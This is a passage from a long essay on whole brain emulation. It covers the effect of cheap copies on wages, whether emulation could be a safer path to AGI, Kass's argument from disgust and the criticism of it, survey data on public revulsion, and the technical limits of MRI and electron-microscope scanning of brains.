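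Wages would collapse only if copying were legal and cheap, some capable people agreed to unlimited copying, and the sellers of the copies' labour competed. Governments could limit copies or set a minimum wage for ems, but a country that did neither would have cheaper labour. Price is a bigger obstacle for now. On the memo's figures, the fastest emulation's thinking would have to become 40 times cheaper before it was profitable to copy even expensive workers. If the price halved every two years, that would take about 11 years.

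Machine learning may well produce AGI before anyone can copy a brain. Hanson's mechanism applies to any worker that someone can copy cheaply, so ordinary AI could push wages down in the same way. His economic argument is therefore a serious objection to any cheap AGI, but it doesn't give us a good reason to prefer machine learning to copying brains.

### Why emulation might be the safer AGI

Engineers who train an AI have to give it acceptable values and check that it has them. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for a system more capable than its makers. If they emulated a human brain instead, they could choose a volunteer whose conduct people had observed for decades, and a faithful copy would have the same motives. They could run many copies of that person, and of others with different views, to work on AI safety and check one another's results.

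Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, treats emulation as a stage on the way to safe AI rather than a stable endpoint. IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI* summarises their hope that humanity would be more likely to survive the arrival of AGI if emulation came first.

Progress in brain emulation would also be easier to judge than progress in AI safety. Scientists could compare an emulated mouse with a living one using ordinary behavioural tests. Success with worms, flies and mice would give society some warning before anyone emulated a human.

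According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom expects a world that gets emulations first to face a second transition later, when AI overtakes them. That transition should be less explosive because the emulations would already be fast and numerous, and they might find AI easier to control because the gap in ability would be smaller. But a copy accurate enough to do useful work may not be accurate enough to preserve the person's values, and human values are often not very nice. He concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that the total risk across both is unclear.

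The memo is more sceptical because emulation will probably come after AGI, a trusted volunteer would have to die for the scan, and small errors in the model might leave the copy "effectively drunk or insane". Researchers can also see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulated brain.

These objections are weaker if governments agree to stop developing more advanced AI. Researchers would then have time to develop emulations, which would not have to compete with better AI. The memo forecasts that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 could run 5,000 emulations at once. At five times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 25,000 people working around the clock. A research effort of that size, staffed by copies of people whom others had good reason to trust, could be extremely valuable. The memo puts the chance that emulations are useful and countries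 agree to such a pause at about 1%.

### Evidence that would favour either side

Trying to emulate a mouse faithfully would be the most informative experiment. If the emulation learned mazes as well as the original mouse but stopped caring for its pups, that would suggest that intelligence is easier to copy than character, as the critics fear. If learning and social behaviour appeared together as the model improved, and both lasted through weeks of running, an emulated human would look safer.

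The leak argument would gain support if AI developers took a learning rule from emulation research and used it to train a leading model more cheaply. The post names Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist says the aim is to discover the brain's "core algorithm". If years of work at Flourish and the large mapping projects produced nothing that AI developers adopted, the estimate of a day would look about right.

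By Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning, frequent theft of computing time from well-defended data centres would count against emulation. An international pause on AI that held for more than a year would count in its favour, because an emulation would take about that long by the memo's estimate, even with help from advanced AI.

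## Revulsion as an objection in itself

Arguments about suffering, consent and safety all depend on there being a victim, but some people would object to a brain in a machine even if it harmed nobody, because the idea revolts them. The best-known defence of taking such a reaction seriously is *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), the longer version of a 1997 magazine article by the bioethicist Leon Kass. He was writing about human cloning, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell.

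### Kass's argument

Kass concedes that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people now accept some things that once repelled them. But he thinks that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that nobody can put fully into words. His examples are incest between father and daughter, sex with animals, mutilating corpses, cannibalism, rape and murder. He thinks people are right to be horrified by these things even if they can't fully explain what is wrong with them. Someone who objected to incest only because of the genetic risks would seem to have missed the point.

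He puts human cloning in the same category. Believers, atheists and many scientists recoil from it, and he denies that this is just because it is new. He argues that such widespread horror is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning that it stands until someone rebuts it. The burden of proof therefore falls on the people who want to go ahead.

Kass also tries to put part of this wisdom into words. He argues that a cloned child would have to live with a set of genes that had "already lived". Cloning, in his view, would also turn having children into a kind of manufacture, in which the maker stands above the product, and would give parents despotic control over who their children are.

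Much of Kass's argument applies with more force to copied brains, though he was not discussing them. An emulation would start with all of someone else's memories, a heavier burden than someone else's genes. Its makers could also edit its wishes, which no parent can do. Kass insists that people are embodied beings, "not merely intellects and wills unfortunately imprisoned in our bodies", and that having children means accepting that we will die and be replaced. Uploading, by contrast, treats the body as dispensable and death as avoidable. He also finds it deeply repugnant to create human embryos solely for experiments, and would presumably feel much the same about growing human neurons to run a computer.

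Kass's long discussion of sex and kinship applies less well to brain copying, since copying an adult doesn't make anyone's parentage unclear. But he wants to reverse the burden of proof for any technology likely to change human nature by intervening in the "human body and mind". In *Preventing a Brave New World*, his testimony to Congress, he recommended a cloning ban partly as a first step towards controlling technologies that threaten a "post-human" future, a description that fits a brain in a machine better than a cloned baby.

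His argument mixes three claims that people could accept separately: that disgust is evidence of a wrong, that it marks a violation of human dignity, and that a democracy should respect disgust whether or not it is right.

### Is disgust evidence of a wrong?

Disgust is evidence of wrongdoing only if people feel it more often about wrongful things than about harmless ones. In terms of odds,

odds of a wrong given disgust = prior odds × P(disgust | wrong) / P(disgust | no wrong).

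Suppose that 80% of wrongful new technologies disgust people, and 20% of harmless ones do. Disgust at a new technology then quadruples the odds that it is wrongful. If 80% of harmless ones disgust people too, disgust doesn't change the odds. Kass's list of horrors helps establish only how often wrongful things disgust people, not how often harmless ones do.

In *Hiding from Humanity*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) points out that disgust has been a common reaction to Jews, mixed-race couples, disabled people in public places and the novels of James Joyce. If Kass says disgust was a good guide in all these cases, his position is monstrous. If he says it was sometimes a bad guide, he needs a way to tell good disgust from bad, and he doesn't offer one. People can also feel no disgust at serious wrongs such as racism and greed, which have often been popular.

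Nussbaum supports her case with experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. He gave people two vials with the same smell of decay and told them one contained cheese and the other faeces. They usually liked the "cheese" and found the "faeces" repellent. People also refused to eat sterilised cockroaches, fudge shaped like dog faeces, and soup from a sterile bedpan, although they knew none of these could hurt them. Nussbaum concludes that disgust is a fear of contamination by things that remind us that we are animals and will decay.

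If she is right, a wet lump of human brain tissue on electrodes should disgust people more than a software copy of a whole person. Yet the copy might have a whole human life to lose, while a culture of 800,000 neurons might feel nothing. Researchers could test the prediction by asking the same people about both. If the tissue disgusted them more, that would be a reason to distrust disgust as a guide to this technology.

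In *Yuck!* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Kelly uses the evolution of disgust to argue against trusting it. He argues that disgust combines two older mechanisms, one for rejecting poisonous food and one for avoiding parasites, and that human societies later used it to enforce their norms and the boundaries between groups. A response that protects against poison and disease should err on the side of caution, because a false alarm means a lost meal and a missed threat can kill, but this bias makes it poorly suited to judging a new technology. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that many of Kelly's later claims rely on the two mechanisms having become a single emotion in humans. Even if they didn't, there seems to be reason to doubt disgust, since a group can attach it to a bad norm as easily as to a good one.

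Kelly concludes that disgust should count for nothing in moral judgement. Besong rejects this in *Being Appropriately Disgusted*, and there is a good case for doing so. An emotion's origin does not determine how well it works now. Fear evolved long before cars, but an experienced driver's sudden fear is still worth heeding. Someone brought up among decent people might likewise feel disgust at cruelty before they could explain why it was cruel.

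Kass could also reply to Nussbaum that disgust is reliable about some subjects and unreliable about others. He might discount disgust at groups of people and keep disgust at acts. That would exclude anti-Semitic disgust and disgust at disabled people, but not disgust at mixed-race marriage or gay sex, which people have condemned as disgusting acts.

The trouble with both replies is that people train their emotions through experience, and nobody has experience of brains that work as computers. Disgust at them is therefore weak evidence of a moral wrong, though it is a good reason to look for one.

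### Disgust that faded and disgust that lasted

In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. The earlier disapproval often came with disgust, and almost nobody now thinks that reaction contained any wisdom.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a closer comparison, because Kass was one of its early critics. In 1972 he worried that making babies without sex would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to marriage. More than ten million people have since been born through IVF. Kass would not accept their number as a refutation, and he quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov saying that "man gets used to everything". He is right that people can get used to wrongs, so fading disgust does not show that a practice is acceptable, and we have to look at how it turned out. The psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues followed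 65 children born through surrogacy or from donated eggs or sperm, the arrangements that most trouble Kass, until they were 20. They found them as well adjusted as young people whose parents had conceived without help.

People are still disgusted by most of the acts on Kass's list. Nussbaum answers that rape, murder and incest with a child harm people who have not consented, and sex with animals usually hurts the animals, so we can condemn these acts without relying on disgust. Kass's case is stronger for mutilating or eating a corpse, because most people would be appalled even if the person had died naturally and nobody was hurt.

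But reasons can override even this disgust. Most people approve of medical students dissecting corpses and surgeons removing organs from them, if the person agreed to it before dying. When survivors of a 1972 plane crash in the Andes ate the bodies of the dead to stay alive, the Catholic Church did not condemn them. People still found what the survivors had done horrible, but did not conclude that it was wrong.

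A medical purpose may explain some of these changes. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* observes that disgust at devices inside the body does not generally extend to pacemakers, which people have come to accept. Kass himself has no objection in principle to gene therapy, because it heals. People could come to accept growing brain tissue to study dementia for the same reason. Growing it to build AGI, or copying a healthy volunteer's brain, would be harder to defend as treatment.

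### Does disgust mark a violation of dignity?

Defenders of disgust think it can alert us when people are being degraded, a wrong that a calculation of harms might miss. In 1995 a federal court in Massachusetts found that conditions in Bridgewater prison, where chemical toilets regularly overflowed, violated the prisoners' right not to suffer cruel and unusual punishment. Anyone disgusted by those cells was responding to a real wrong, whether or not the sewage made a prisoner ill. Nussbaum agrees that if disgust reliably accompanied violations of dignity, the law should take it seriously.

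She thinks disgust more often causes them. Guards who stop prisoners from washing soon see them as less than human, which makes the prisoners easier to torture. According to Times Higher Education, Kelly's book *Yuck! The Nature and Moral Significance of Disgust* describes a similar effect in brain scans. When people look at others who disgust them, a brain region involved in dealing with people fails to activate.

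Revulsion is a serious problem for anyone who objects to brains in machines out of respect for human dignity, because if an emulation turned out to be a person, revulsion would make others less likely to treat it as one. People who had spent years calling it an abomination might be relieved to delete it.

The best answer separates disgust at an act from disgust at its victim. The legal scholars William Miller and Dan Kahan think we need disgust to recognise and condemn cruelty, and the proper target of that disgust is the torturer. Kass makes the same separation when he attacks cloning but reminds his readers that clones would be human beings. Keeping the two apart is difficult in practice, because everyone would be looking at the strange emulation rather than the ordinary engineer who made it.

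Nussbaum's explanation of disgust also fits Kass less well than it fits the people in Rozin's experiments. She traces disgust to the wish not to be an animal that decays. Uploading is meant to satisfy that wish, but Kass opposes uploading in defense of the mortal body. On her theory, some of the enthusiasm for leaving the body behind may come from disgust.

Kass's claim about dignity therefore deserves consideration, but it needs support from reasons about the act itself. If owning and editing a person's mind is degrading, critics should be able to explain why to someone who feels no disgust, because disgust alone does not show whose dignity is at stake.

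### Should a democracy respect disgust anyway?

The English judge Patrick Devlin gave the classic argument for treating revulsion as an objection in itself in a 1959 lecture. A government committee had recommended legalising gay sex between consenting adults, on the principle that the law should leave private conduct alone if it harms nobody else. Devlin replied that a society needs a shared morality to survive, and may defend that morality as it defends its government. His test for banning something was whether an ordinary person, "the man on the Clapham omnibus", felt intolerance, indignation and disgust towards it, rather than just disapproval.

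Kass also appeals to public opinion when he says that an overwhelming majority would support a ban on cloning. But he can't rely on Devlin's argument. As Nussbaum notes, Devlin values disgust as a sign of what the culture believes, whereas Kass values it as a corrective to a modern culture he believes is corrupt.

Nussbaum agrees with Devlin that a society needs shared values, but thinks that basic rights, including personal liberty, can supply them. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Reason, she adds that a parent whose child has been murdered can give others reasons to share their anger, while someone disgusted by gay men has no reasons to give. The difference matters because a law also binds people who don't share the feeling behind it.

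A defender of Devlin can question whether her alternative is neutral. In *Decay Prone*, a review of her book, Mulhall describes a long-standing suspicion that liberal tolerance is itself a partisan moral position. If the state may enforce the liberal view of how people should live together, it is unclear why a majority could not enforce a different one.

This reply is reasonable, but it justifies refusing public funding much better than it justifies a ban. Nobody has a right to a research grant, so voters may refuse to pay for work that repels them. Stopping a company or a volunteer from doing the work with their own money requires a reason that they could at least recognise as one. Nuisance law protects the public from disgusting smells, but a brain in a data centre would not expose the public to anything similar.

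Even the modest version of Devlin's argument, about funding, needs a public that really is disgusted.

### How much revulsion is there?

In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues asked 1,007 people to judge a story about uploading. A scientist injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated nine statements, including "The scientist's decision was appalling". The researchers combined these ratings into a scale of moral approval from 1 to 7.

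| Belief about life after death | Participants | Average approval | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 | 4.41 to 4.74 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 | 4.07 to 4.36 |
| There is some form of it | 340 | 3.91 | 3.75 to 4.06 |

The overall average is about 4.2, just above the scale's midpoint of 4. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of only about 1.45 points, so if the scores roughly followed a bell curve, fewer than one person in ten averaged below 2. This means that opinion was divided, but few people were revolted.

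The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The group was also unusual, since about 65% were atheists or agnostics and about 60% had a degree. Believers approved least, so a more religious sample would probably have given a lower average approval. Participants' answers may also have reflected their attitudes to suicide, because the scientist's body dies in the story. However, an earlier study by the same researchers found that controlling for those attitudes did not remove the effects of disgust or science fiction.

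In that earlier work, people who were more sensitive to sexual disgust or who cared more about moral purity approved of uploading less. People who had more exposure to science fiction or were more anxious about death approved of it more. Religious people approved less in an American sample, but not in a Finnish one.

The link with sexual disgust is odd, since the scientist's upload involves no sex. It suggests that condemnation depends partly on temperament, although Kass could reply that sensitive people notice what others miss. The link with science fiction seems to count against Kass's claim that novelty has little to do with revulsion, but it may only mean that people who like technology read more science fiction. *The shallow of your smile* found a similar link for software that alters the emotional tone of a voice, which participants generally thought acceptable.

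In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes of Human Brain Organoids* (2026), 45% of American adults agreed that using brain organoids in science and technology would make life better for the average person, 19.7% disagreed, and about a third had no view either way. But slightly more people saw organoids as mostly or very risky for the average American (27.8%) than as mostly or very beneficial (24.5%).

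Sawai, Koike and Kataoka (2026), in *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research*, asked more directly about the kind of worry that interests Kass. Of 326 people recruited online in 2022, 48% were concerned that organoids were unnatural, 48% that they violated human dignity, and 28% that scientists were playing God. Many more were concerned about unforeseen risks (95%) and commercialisation (84%). Yet at least 94% supported the research for each of four purposes: understanding the brain, finding the causes of its diseases, developing treatments, and developing drugs. This suggests that people can believe research violates human dignity and still want it to continue.

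That support might not extend to organoid computers. The survey covered medicine and basic science, and Sawai and colleagues call for separate research on using human neurons in AI. When they asked which future abilities would be worrying in an organoid, the most common answer, at 80%, was advanced thought, which AGI would require.

Americans are more hostile to brain implants for healthy people. An early Pew Research Center survey found far more concern than enthusiasm about a chip that would improve concentration and information processing. When Pew asked a representative sample about a similar chip in 2021, 56% said its widespread use would be a bad idea for society and 13% said it would be a good one. This is the clearest majority against any of these technologies, even though the chip would not require removing the brain from the body. However, respondents may have been thinking of safety,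 hacking or inequality rather than feeling disgust.

Kass's argument shifts the burden of proof only when revulsion is widespread, as he believed it was for cloning. These surveys found support, division and much indifference towards organoids and uploading. A proper test would ask a representative sample how disgusted they felt by specific proposals, such as using human neurons to do office work or having a copy of a dead volunteer run a laboratory. It would ask them again after they had heard the arguments on each side, because Kass claims that the revulsion would persist.

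## What a brain scan can capture

Most objections to copying a person assume that the copy would resemble that person, which depends first on what a scanner can record. MRI is safe for living volunteers, but each point in the image combines signals from hundreds of neurons at best, and usually from hundreds of thousands. Microscopes can show individual synapses, but only in dead tissue, and researchers have used them to map less than a millionth of a human brain.

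### What MRI measures

An MRI scanner detects hydrogen, most of it in water. Its magnet makes slightly more hydrogen nuclei line up with the field than against it, and a radio pulse knocks them out of line. They give off a faint radio signal as they recover, and how fast they recover depends on the surrounding tissue. A structural scan uses these differences to separate grey matter, which contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, from white matter, which is mostly axons. It measures the shape and volume of each region but does not show individual cells.

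Diffusion MRI measures how water moves. Inside a bundle of axons, water moves more easily along the fibres than across them, so software can estimate the bundle's route by following the easiest direction from one voxel to the next. A bundle a millimetre across can contain hundreds of thousands of axons. Where two bundles cross, the software may follow the wrong one. Water moves equally well both ways along an axon, so the scan cannot show which end sends the signals.

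Functional MRI detects neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, and the body responds by sending them more oxygen-rich blood, which has different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood. This response takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, whereas a neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image. Taking images faster does not help much, because the blood responds slowly.

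All three kinds of scan become noisier as the voxels get smaller. A voxel half as wide contains an eighth as much water and gives about an eighth of the signal. Repeating the scan and averaging the results helps, but only in proportion to the square root of the scanning time. If w is the width of a voxel and t is the scanning time,

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ w³ × √t.

A scan with voxels half as wide takes 64 times as long to produce an equally clear image. During the scan, the volunteer's head moves slightly with every breath and heartbeat, which blurs the image.

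Functional scans typically use voxels a few millimetres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.56 millimetres as the state of the art for a whole brain in a custom 7-tesla scanner, and just under 0.5 millimetres in the 11.7-tesla Iseult machine near Paris. Structural scans can be finer. In 2017 Falk Lüsebrink and colleagues in Magdeburg reached 0.25 millimetres by combining about eight hours of scans of one volunteer. Diffusion scans are coarser. In 2021 Fuyixue Wang and colleagues needed nine two-hour sessions to reach 0.76 millimetres. These are still among the finest images of whole living brains.

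The best-mapped piece of human cortex has about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses per cubic millimetre. At that density, a voxel half a millimetre wide contains about 2,000 neurons and 19 million synapses, and even one a quarter of a millimetre wide contains about 250 neurons and over two million synapses.

A synapse is between 200 and 800 nanometres wide. Shrinking the voxels from half a millimetre to 500 nanometres would make them a thousand times narrower, so by the formula above a scan would take 10^18 times as long. A ten-minute scan would then last more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Stronger magnets increase the signal, but Iseult's field is only about four times that of a good hospital scanner, so they cannot make up for such an increase in scan time.

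### What the Digital Brain took from its scan

Fudan University's Digital Brain, which Lu and colleagues built from scans of Jianfeng Feng, shows how much modellers have to add to an MRI scan. Its 86 billion model neurons are spread over 23,863 voxels, an average of 3.6 million each, but the number varies widely between regions. An earlier account of the project by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, gives about 834,000 neurons per voxel in the cortex and 42.5 million in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain with tiny, densely packed neurons. Each voxel is three millimetres wide, so it has 216 times the volume of the half-millimetre voxels that the best scanners can achieve.

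Based on Feng's diffusion scan, the model includes only 0.72% of the possible links between voxels. These are still about four million links, and they contain information specific to his brain.

The finer wiring came from other data and from assumptions. Inside each cortical voxel, the team arranged the neurons in layers, partly following a published map of the visual cortex of cats. In the other regions, it connected neurons within a voxel at random. It used published scans of a synaptic protein and existing anatomical data to set the share of connections that stayed inside a voxel. The team assumed that every long-range connection is excitatory, and gave neurons an average of 1,000 inputs in most regions and 100 in the cerebellum. Those averages come to about 24 trillion synapses, half the published total of 47.8 trillion. The difference may arise because the team counted each connection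 once for each of two receptor types.

If the team rebuilt the model from the same scan using different random numbers, it would get a different set of connections, and neither set would match those in the man's brain.

### Why fitting a signal does not recover the wiring

The model's correlation of 0.93 with Feng's resting signal measures fit, not prediction. The team also shifted the two signals by two images to line them up.

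Many different sets of connections could produce the same match, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten, because there are far more synapses than measurements. The scanner took an image every 0.8 seconds, so an hour of scanning would give 4,500 images of 23,863 voxels, or about 107 million measurements. With 47.8 trillion synapses, that is one measurement for every 445,000 synapses. The most intensively scanned volunteers have spent about 200 hours in the machine, which would still leave about 2,200 synapses per measurement. The measurements also provide less information than their number suggests, because the blood responds so slowly that successive images are largely the same.

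The team therefore estimated only distributions of synaptic strength, not individual values. It fitted these on a much smaller version of the model, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron. It then drew the strengths for the full model from the same distributions and got nearly the same signals. If two models can match the recording when one has 430 times as many neurons as the other, we cannot infer from the recording how many neurons there are, let alone which ones are connected.

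In the picture-rating task, the correlation was above 0.98 in the visual region, which the team had fitted. It averaged 0.53 across the brain but varied widely, with 0.79 in the cerebellum but only 0.37 in the regions beneath the cortex and 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual region tended to match better, which suggests that the coarse map from the diffusion scan is somewhat useful.

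The team trained a program to predict the subject's ratings from his real brain activity, then gave it the model's activity instead. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings, based on only 30 pictures. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.77, wider than the published interval of 0.44 to 0.69. The model had also received his recorded visual response to those pictures, so it may only have passed on information about his preferences that was already in the recording.

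To help show whether the personal scan matters, the team could put the same visual recordings into a model built from someone else's anatomy. If that model predicted Feng's brain activity and ratings equally well, the fit would not depend on how his brain's wiring differs from other people's.

### Slicing a brain for an electron microscope

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To follow every connection, researchers therefore need voxels about 10 to 20 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details less than about 250 nanometres apart, so most mapping projects have used electron microscopes.

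Technicians pump a fixative through the animal's blood vessels as it dies. They then cut the brain into slabs about a millimetre thick and soak them in osmium or another heavy metal. The metal sticks to cell membranes and makes them visible under an electron beam. Finally, the technicians harden the tissue in resin.

There are two main ways to image a slab of brain tissue. A diamond knife can cut the slab into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, which go under the microscope one by one. Or the microscope can image the slab's surface, then a knife or an ion beam removes a thin layer to expose the next surface. An ion beam can remove as little as five nanometres at a time, so it gives better detail in depth, but it is slower over large areas.

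The fastest machines scan with 91 electron beams at once. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but stoppages and sample changes reduce this to between 100 and 200 million over the long run.

### Swelling it for a light microscope

In expansion microscopy, technicians soak sections of fixed brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout the tissue, and the proteins attach to the gel. They then loosen the proteins from one another so that the tissue can stretch. When they add water, the gel swells evenly, moving the proteins apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. A second round of gel and water enlarges the tissue further.

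At 16 times the original size, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to separate them. Researchers can also add fluorescent antibodies that attach to particular proteins, so the same image can show a synapse's shape and some of its chemistry.

LICONN, a version of expansion microscopy, can trace neurons about as accurately as electron microscopy. Its developers imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. Another system, ExA-SPIM, can image a whole mouse brain in 24 hours per colour, but its resolution is far too coarse to trace every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think better optics could combine LICONN's detail with the speed of the best electron microscopes, using much cheaper equipment. Nobody had demonstrated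 this when their report was published in September 2025.

### Tracing and proofreading

Tracing software may mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces, which loses connections, or merge parts of different neurons, which gives a neuron connections that belong to another cell.

Even rare mistakes matter because axons are so long. An axon that runs for a millimetre passes through 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth. Software that made one mistake in every 10,000 images would make about five on that axon alone. A missing or damaged section is worse because it interrupts every neuron that passes through it.

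Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human proofreader needs about 40 hours to correct the local branches of one axon from a pyramidal cell, a common and especially complicated type of neuron in the mouse cortex. At $10 an hour, that costs about $400.

Two recent inventions could reduce the work. One is PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research that generates many ways of joining the pieces and checks which results look like real neurons. According to its developers, it makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images, though nobody has yet shown that this holds for other kinds of data.

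The other invention gives each neuron a chemical barcode. The non-profit E11 Bio uses viruses to make neurons produce random combinations of 18 proteins. Two pieces of axon with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if the tissue between them is missing. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, and the best virus researchers can inject into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Barcoding a human brain would therefore require delivering genes to nearly every neuron before death, which has not been done in any ordinary brain donor.

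### The largest samples and what they cost

The largest mouse sample in the 2025 report is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The project also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse before it died. The sample is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of its axons. Other teams are working on samples ten times as large.

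The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. Surgeons removed it from the temporal cortex of a woman with epilepsy, and in 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of it. The images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes). The original release included only 104 manually proofread neurons, out of roughly 16,000 in the sample.

Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for how much of a human brain this is: 0.00007% in the text and 0.000001% in a table. The sample's volume is about 1.05 cubic millimetres and an average brain's is about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the fraction is

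1.05 / 1,200,000 ≈ 0.00009%.

The figure in the text is close, since brains vary in size, but the one in the table is nearly 90 times too small.

The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mammalian neurons are harder to map because they are larger and more complicated. The 17-year estimate for a mouse brain that Schons read in 2023 came from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. According to Asimov Press, the charity estimated that imaging all 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million and proofreading them would cost $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron for proofreading alone. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues give a lower estimate for proofreading, upwards of $1 billion.

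Schons's newer estimate of $100 million for the whole mouse brain comes to about $1.40 per neuron. PATHFINDER's speed, which Asimov Press gives as 67,200 cubic microns an hour, provides a rough check on such a large reduction. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. Without the 84-fold improvement, the same calculation gives $6.3 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range, so the two sources agree fairly well about the old cost.

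The new estimate is possible but has little room for error. After proofreading, it leaves only $26 million for everything else, about a tenth of what Wellcome expected to spend on imaging. It will be right only if expansion microscopy becomes both fast and cheap, or if barcodes remove most of the remaining proofreading. A few hundred million dollars is a safer guess, and that is still far below Wellcome's figures.

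### From a mouse to a person

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. The table shows what a scan of each would require, assuming voxels 10 nanometres wide, two bytes per voxel and the working speeds given above.

| | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Voxels | 5 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Uncompressed data | 1 exabyte (10^18 bytes) | 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10^21 bytes) |
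| Imaging with one 91-beam microscope | 80 to 160 years | 190,000 to 380,000 years |
| Proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed | 7.4 million hours | 18 billion hours |

Zanichelli and colleagues say that imaging a human brain within a decade would require about 30,000 electron microscopes. That is 300,000 microscope-years, which fits the range in the table. They estimate that an advanced microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run, which would put the cost of imaging alone between $2.6 trillion and $13 trillion. Scaling up the $100 million mouse estimate by volume gives only $240 billion, but this assumes that the cheaper methods work in mice and then work equally well on a brain thousands of times larger. Nobody has attempted expansion microscopy on anything close to that scale, and tissue distortion is still a problem.

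The largest technology companies could probably store a compressed scan of a human brain. Uncompressed, the scan would fill about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025, which totaled roughly 16 zettabytes. But software can already compress electron microscope images up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing of neurons, which would reduce the scan to about 19 exabytes.

A coarser scan would be much easier. SYNAPSE, a group of laboratories in Asia and Australia, plans to X-ray a whole human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, scanning a human brain would take a little over two years. The scan would show where cells are and where large bundles of axons run, in far more detail than MRI. It would not show individual synapses, and much of the wiring would still be guesswork.

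Modellers also need recordings from the living brain, which are hard to get from people. Recording large numbers of neurons with light requires genetic modification, which is not an option for human volunteers. During brain surgery, researchers can record about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Modellers would have to use the shapes, connections and chemistry of nearly all the other neurons to infer how they behaved.

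### What even the best scans miss

Electron microscopy shows the shapes of neurons, the positions and sizes of their synapses, and many of the structures inside them. It gives some clues about whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, but reveals little about which chemical a neuron releases, which receptors detect that chemical on the other side of the synapse, or which ion channels a neuron has and where they are. The receptors affect the strength of a synapse, and the ion channels affect how readily a neuron fires. Electron microscopy also often fails to show gap junctions, which are only about two nanometres wide.

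Expansion microscopy can fill some of these gaps. LICONN's developers labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, along with a protein found in the gap junctions of astrocytes, which are non-neuronal cells. Other researchers have labelled more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. But mouse brains contain 500 to 850 different peptides, and about half are neuropeptides, small molecules that can change how neurons behave for seconds or hours. No scan can yet map all of them together with their receptors.

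Any scan of dead tissue also records the brain at only one moment. It may show the physical results of learning, such as a synapse that has grown, but not how that synapse would change after the next experience. An AGI built from the scan would need that information to keep learning.

To find out how many of these details a copy needs, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest starting with individual synapses in mice. Researchers would measure how strongly one neuron affects another, then expand the same tissue and label its receptors. Modellers could leave out most of the chemistry if the size of a synapse and a few proteins were enough to predict its strength. But if two synapses that looked the same in every label often behaved differently, they would need to find out what was missing.

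A more decisive experiment would use a whole animal. Larval zebrafish are good candidates because their brains are small and transparent, and microscopes can already record from about 80% of the brain at once. A team would record a fish's brain activity, stimulate chosen neurons with light to see what each one affects, and then scan the same brain with as many molecular labels as possible. They would build one model from the wiring alone, another that also included cell types, and further models with receptors, gap junctions and neuropeptides. They would then test how well each model predicted the fish's responses to stimulation that they had not used to build the model.

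Adding detail should improve the predictions up to a point. If they stopped improving once the model's errors were smaller than the fish's trial-to-trial variation, the details included by then would be enough for that fish over that period. The team would need to repeat the test after several days of learning, and others would need to confirm the result in mouse cortex, where neurons are more complicated. If wiring and cell types were enough in both animals, the mapping methods now in development would capture most of what a copy needs. If each new set of proteins kept improving the predictions, the scans would need far more than 20 labels, and every cost estimate above would be too low.

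## Whether a copied wiring diagram behaves like a brain

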